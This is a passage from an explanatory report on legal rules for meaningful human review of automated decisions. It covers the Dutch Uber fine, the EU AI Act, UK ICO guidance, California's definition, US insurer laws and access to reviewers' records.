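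In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The French authority, CNIL, which worked on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that its Dutch counterpart found a "complete absence of human intervention" in suspensions for suspected fraud, and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it will appeal, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The decision is less useful than the 2023 judgment as a guide to auditing reviewers, because the authority found no review at all and so didn't have to decide how good a review must be.

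The authority's 2025 draft guidance on that question would require reviewers to have real power to overrule an algorithm and to use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions for permissible automated decisions. A company could then automate a decision even if a person could have made it. If that became law, fewer cases would depend on whether the human review was real.

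### Duties to provide enough capable reviewers

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that these duties, like the Act's logging duties, start in December 2027. An amending law postponed them just before they were due to start. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

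Training records and job descriptions would help a deployer prove competence and authority. An override rule like the one for Australia's aged-care assessors would show that assessors lack authority over the level of home support. The word "support" in the Act could well include enough time to read the file, but the Act doesn't specify this, and a deployer could argue that it means software and technical help.

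The EU's Platform Work Directive is more explicit. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Companies like Uber must provide enough staff to oversee their automated systems. These staff must have authority to override the systems, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. A human must also take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Caseloads and disciplinary records are therefore direct evidence of compliance. If the invented one-minute insurer were a ride-hailing company, penalising staff for disagreeing with the model would probably be illegal.

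### The UK's test for each decision

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A to the UK GDPR. Under that article, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act also relaxed the old prohibition on such decisions, so organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, although stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards must let people learn about the decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

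The ICO, which enforces both data protection and freedom of information law, asks whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a March 2026 ICO report based on work with more than 30 employers, applies this test to recruitment. Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded from the evidence that the decisions were often solely automated. When there were many applications, employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped hiring managers from relying too much on the tools' scores.

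In one case study, a tool rated candidates green, amber or red. The manager had been trained to review every score, but she concentrated on the greens, looked at some ambers and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treated the red rejections as solely automated, even though she had clicked the button.

The ICO's test applies to each candidate separately. This avoids a weakness of New York's hiring-audit law, under which an employer assesses the tool's role in general. Suppose a tool rates 100 candidates green, 200 amber and 700 red, and the manager reads every green application, half the ambers and none of the reds. Then 800 of the 1,000 decisions had no meaningful human involvement, regardless of the hiring policy. A log of opened applications would show most of this, and the time spent on each would help identify the ones the manager only glanced at.

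Mislabelling the process also harms the rejected candidates. An employer that admits it automated the rejections has to offer the safeguards. If it wrongly claims that a manager decided, the candidates get neither a real review nor the chance to ask for one.

The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), gives more detailed advice. Consultation on it closed in May. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* lists the draft's main criteria, including when the reviewer gets involved, whether she can change the result, her training and the data she sees. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* notes that helping to design the system doesn't count. In August, Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* reported that the final version was due later in the year, with a statutory code to follow.

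The regulator's most useful comments for a deployer audit date from 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), it advised that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding an AI. It also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output. Sensibly, a high agreement rate alone wouldn't count against them.

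### California's definition and the doctor's signature

California's privacy regulator has written one of the most precise definitions. Under rules that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, a person counts as involved in a significant decision only if she meets three conditions:

- She knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
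- She has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If nobody meets all three conditions, the business generally has to tell people about the technology, explain how it used it and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Training records are evidence about the first condition, the documents reviewers opened about the second, and the override rule about the third. In the New York example, a recruiter had time to read at most 320 of 1,000 applications, so she couldn't have met the second condition for the other 680. The rules will probably matter most for employers, because California's privacy law exempts much of the bank and health insurer data that other privacy laws cover.

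For health insurance, several states instead require a clinician to make the decision. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each such refusal personally, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas prohibits refusals made "wholly or partly" by an automated system.

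A signature and a valid licence show that a doctor was formally responsible, but they are weak evidence that she used her own judgement. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim, as reporters found at Cigna, would be strong evidence that an insurer had not complied with Arizona's rule. The Texas wording may be the strictest, because an insurer with careful doctors might still break it if the AI's recommendation formed part of the decision. The insurer could reply that its AI only gathers evidence, and a regulator would need to see the doctor's screen to check that claim.

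### Federal law on reviewers' pay

The most direct legal rule on incentives predates the current interest in AI. Federal regulations for employee benefits bar disability plans and most health plans from basing hiring, pay, dismissal or promotion on how likely someone is to support denying benefits. The rule covers claims reviewers and the medical experts who advise them.

A bonus for each refusal would plainly break the rule. A target for agreement with an AI is harder to classify. It penalises a reviewer for going against the AI's advice, whether she pays the claim or refuses it, so the employer could say that the target rewards consistency. But whenever the AI recommends refusal, she can protect her pay only by refusing.

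Disciplinary records could show how the target works in practice. Suppose 40 reviewers paid claims against the AI's advice and managers penalised 36 of them, while another 40 refused claims against its advice and managers penalised two. The target would then look much more like a reward for refusals. A volume target could have a similar effect if paying a claim takes longer than refusing it, although a court might not accept that the rule covers this.

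In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the US Supreme Court gave courts another reason to examine management. It held that a company that both decides claims and pays them has a conflict of interest, which judges should weigh when they review a refusal. The conflict matters less if the company has taken steps to protect accuracy, such as penalising wrong decisions regardless of who benefits. An insurer is therefore in a better position if it can show that it investigates wrongful refusals as readily as wrongful payments.

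### Where federal law overrides the states

Like state insurance examinations, the state rules on clinicians largely don't reach Medicare Advantage or self-funded employer plans. Under Medicare Advantage's own rules, a doctor or another suitable professional must review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Self-funded employer plans must follow the federal rule on reviewers' pay.

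Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI rules. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court, but the order itself doesn't cancel any state law.

### Who can get the records?

| Who asks | What they can demand | When | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance or bank examiner | Business records, including pay plans and caseloads, and interviews with staff | At any time, without a complaint | Often a final report in insurance, usually little in banking |
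| Data protection authority | Any information it needs to investigate the use of personal data | After a complaint or on its own initiative | Often the decision, rarely the underlying records |
| Court | Records relevant to the claims, with much wider disclosure in the US than in most of Europe | After somebody sues | The judgment, though many records may stay sealed |
| Private auditor | Whatever the deployer agrees to provide | At any time, including before the system goes live | Whatever the deployer chooses or the law requires |
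| Affected person | Her own data, and sometimes an explanation of the decision | Usually after the decision | Whatever she chooses to publish |

A data protection authority can demand records of bonus schemes and shift rotas, which may not appear in the logs the AI Act requires, if they help show whether a decision was solely automated. The UK's 2025 Act added powers to require interviews and to make a company pay for a report by an approved expert. That expert could carry out much of a deployer audit without the company's consent.

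Even with these powers, regulators can take years to act. The case behind the 2026 Uber fine began with a complaint that the CNIL received in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The ICO's work with recruiters shows that a regulator can examine a group of employers before many individuals complain. But the ICO's case study doesn't identify the employer, so the rejected candidates can't use it to challenge their own results.

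The affected person is in the weakest position to demand evidence. In the Uber and Ola cases, the Amsterdam appeal court ordered the companies to disclose the factors behind certain automated decisions and their relative weight in general terms, but it limited this right to solely automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"; Metikoš, 2023) criticises that limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data protection authority had taken a wider view of this right in 2020.

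Under the Amsterdam reading, a driver who suspects that a reviewer merely approved the software's result may not get an explanation unless a court first finds that the review wasn't real. Even a successful request produces information about the algorithm, not the reviewer's caseload that day. The AI Act partly fills this gap. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, people affected by many such decisions will have a right to an explanation of the AI's role, even if a human made the final choice.

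Organisations don't always hand over the documents promptly after a court orders access, either. In October 2023 a court imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber for failing to comply with the Amsterdam ruling, according to the EU agency Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

The burden of proof can matter more than access to evidence. The three drivers won without seeing the risk team's caseloads because Uber had to show that its staff had really intervened, and it failed to do so. This burden gives companies a reason to keep good records, but it also lets them choose which records to present, so a company with one well-documented interview may look better than it deserves. A court or regulator should therefore ask for figures on all the cases, or for a random sample of them.

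### Trade secrets and the privacy of staff

Uber argued that explaining its fraud checks would help competitors and teach dishonest drivers how to avoid detection. The appeal court accepted that trade secrets can limit disclosure but did not accept that they justified withholding everything. As Metikoš explains, the companies could disclose some information and still protect the rest. In a 2025 case about a credit check in Austria, the CJEU added that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person requesting it may see.

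The argument is weaker for staffing records. A competitor would learn little about a fraud model from knowing that each investigator handles 60 cases a day. A fraudster might learn that checks are hurried, which is a fair reason to give the figure to a regulator in confidence, but not to withhold it from everyone. The judge in *Lokken* made a similar distinction, ordering UnitedHealth to produce pay and disciplinary records but not its source code.

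Staff privacy is a more serious objection, because a log of how long each reviewer spends on each file is also a detailed record of that person's work. Under the GDPR, an employer may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say in any technology that can monitor their performance. Employees may reasonably fear that managers will use audit data to identify the slowest reviewers, who could be the most careful.

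An auditor can reduce the risk by replacing names with codes, collecting only a few weeks of data and reporting results only for teams. She would still need to compare individual reviewers, so the works council could hold the key to the codes, and the employer could agree in writing not to use the data for discipline. Many employers already time their staff to enforce quotas, and they can't convincingly cite privacy as a reason to deny an auditor the same figures in a less personal form.
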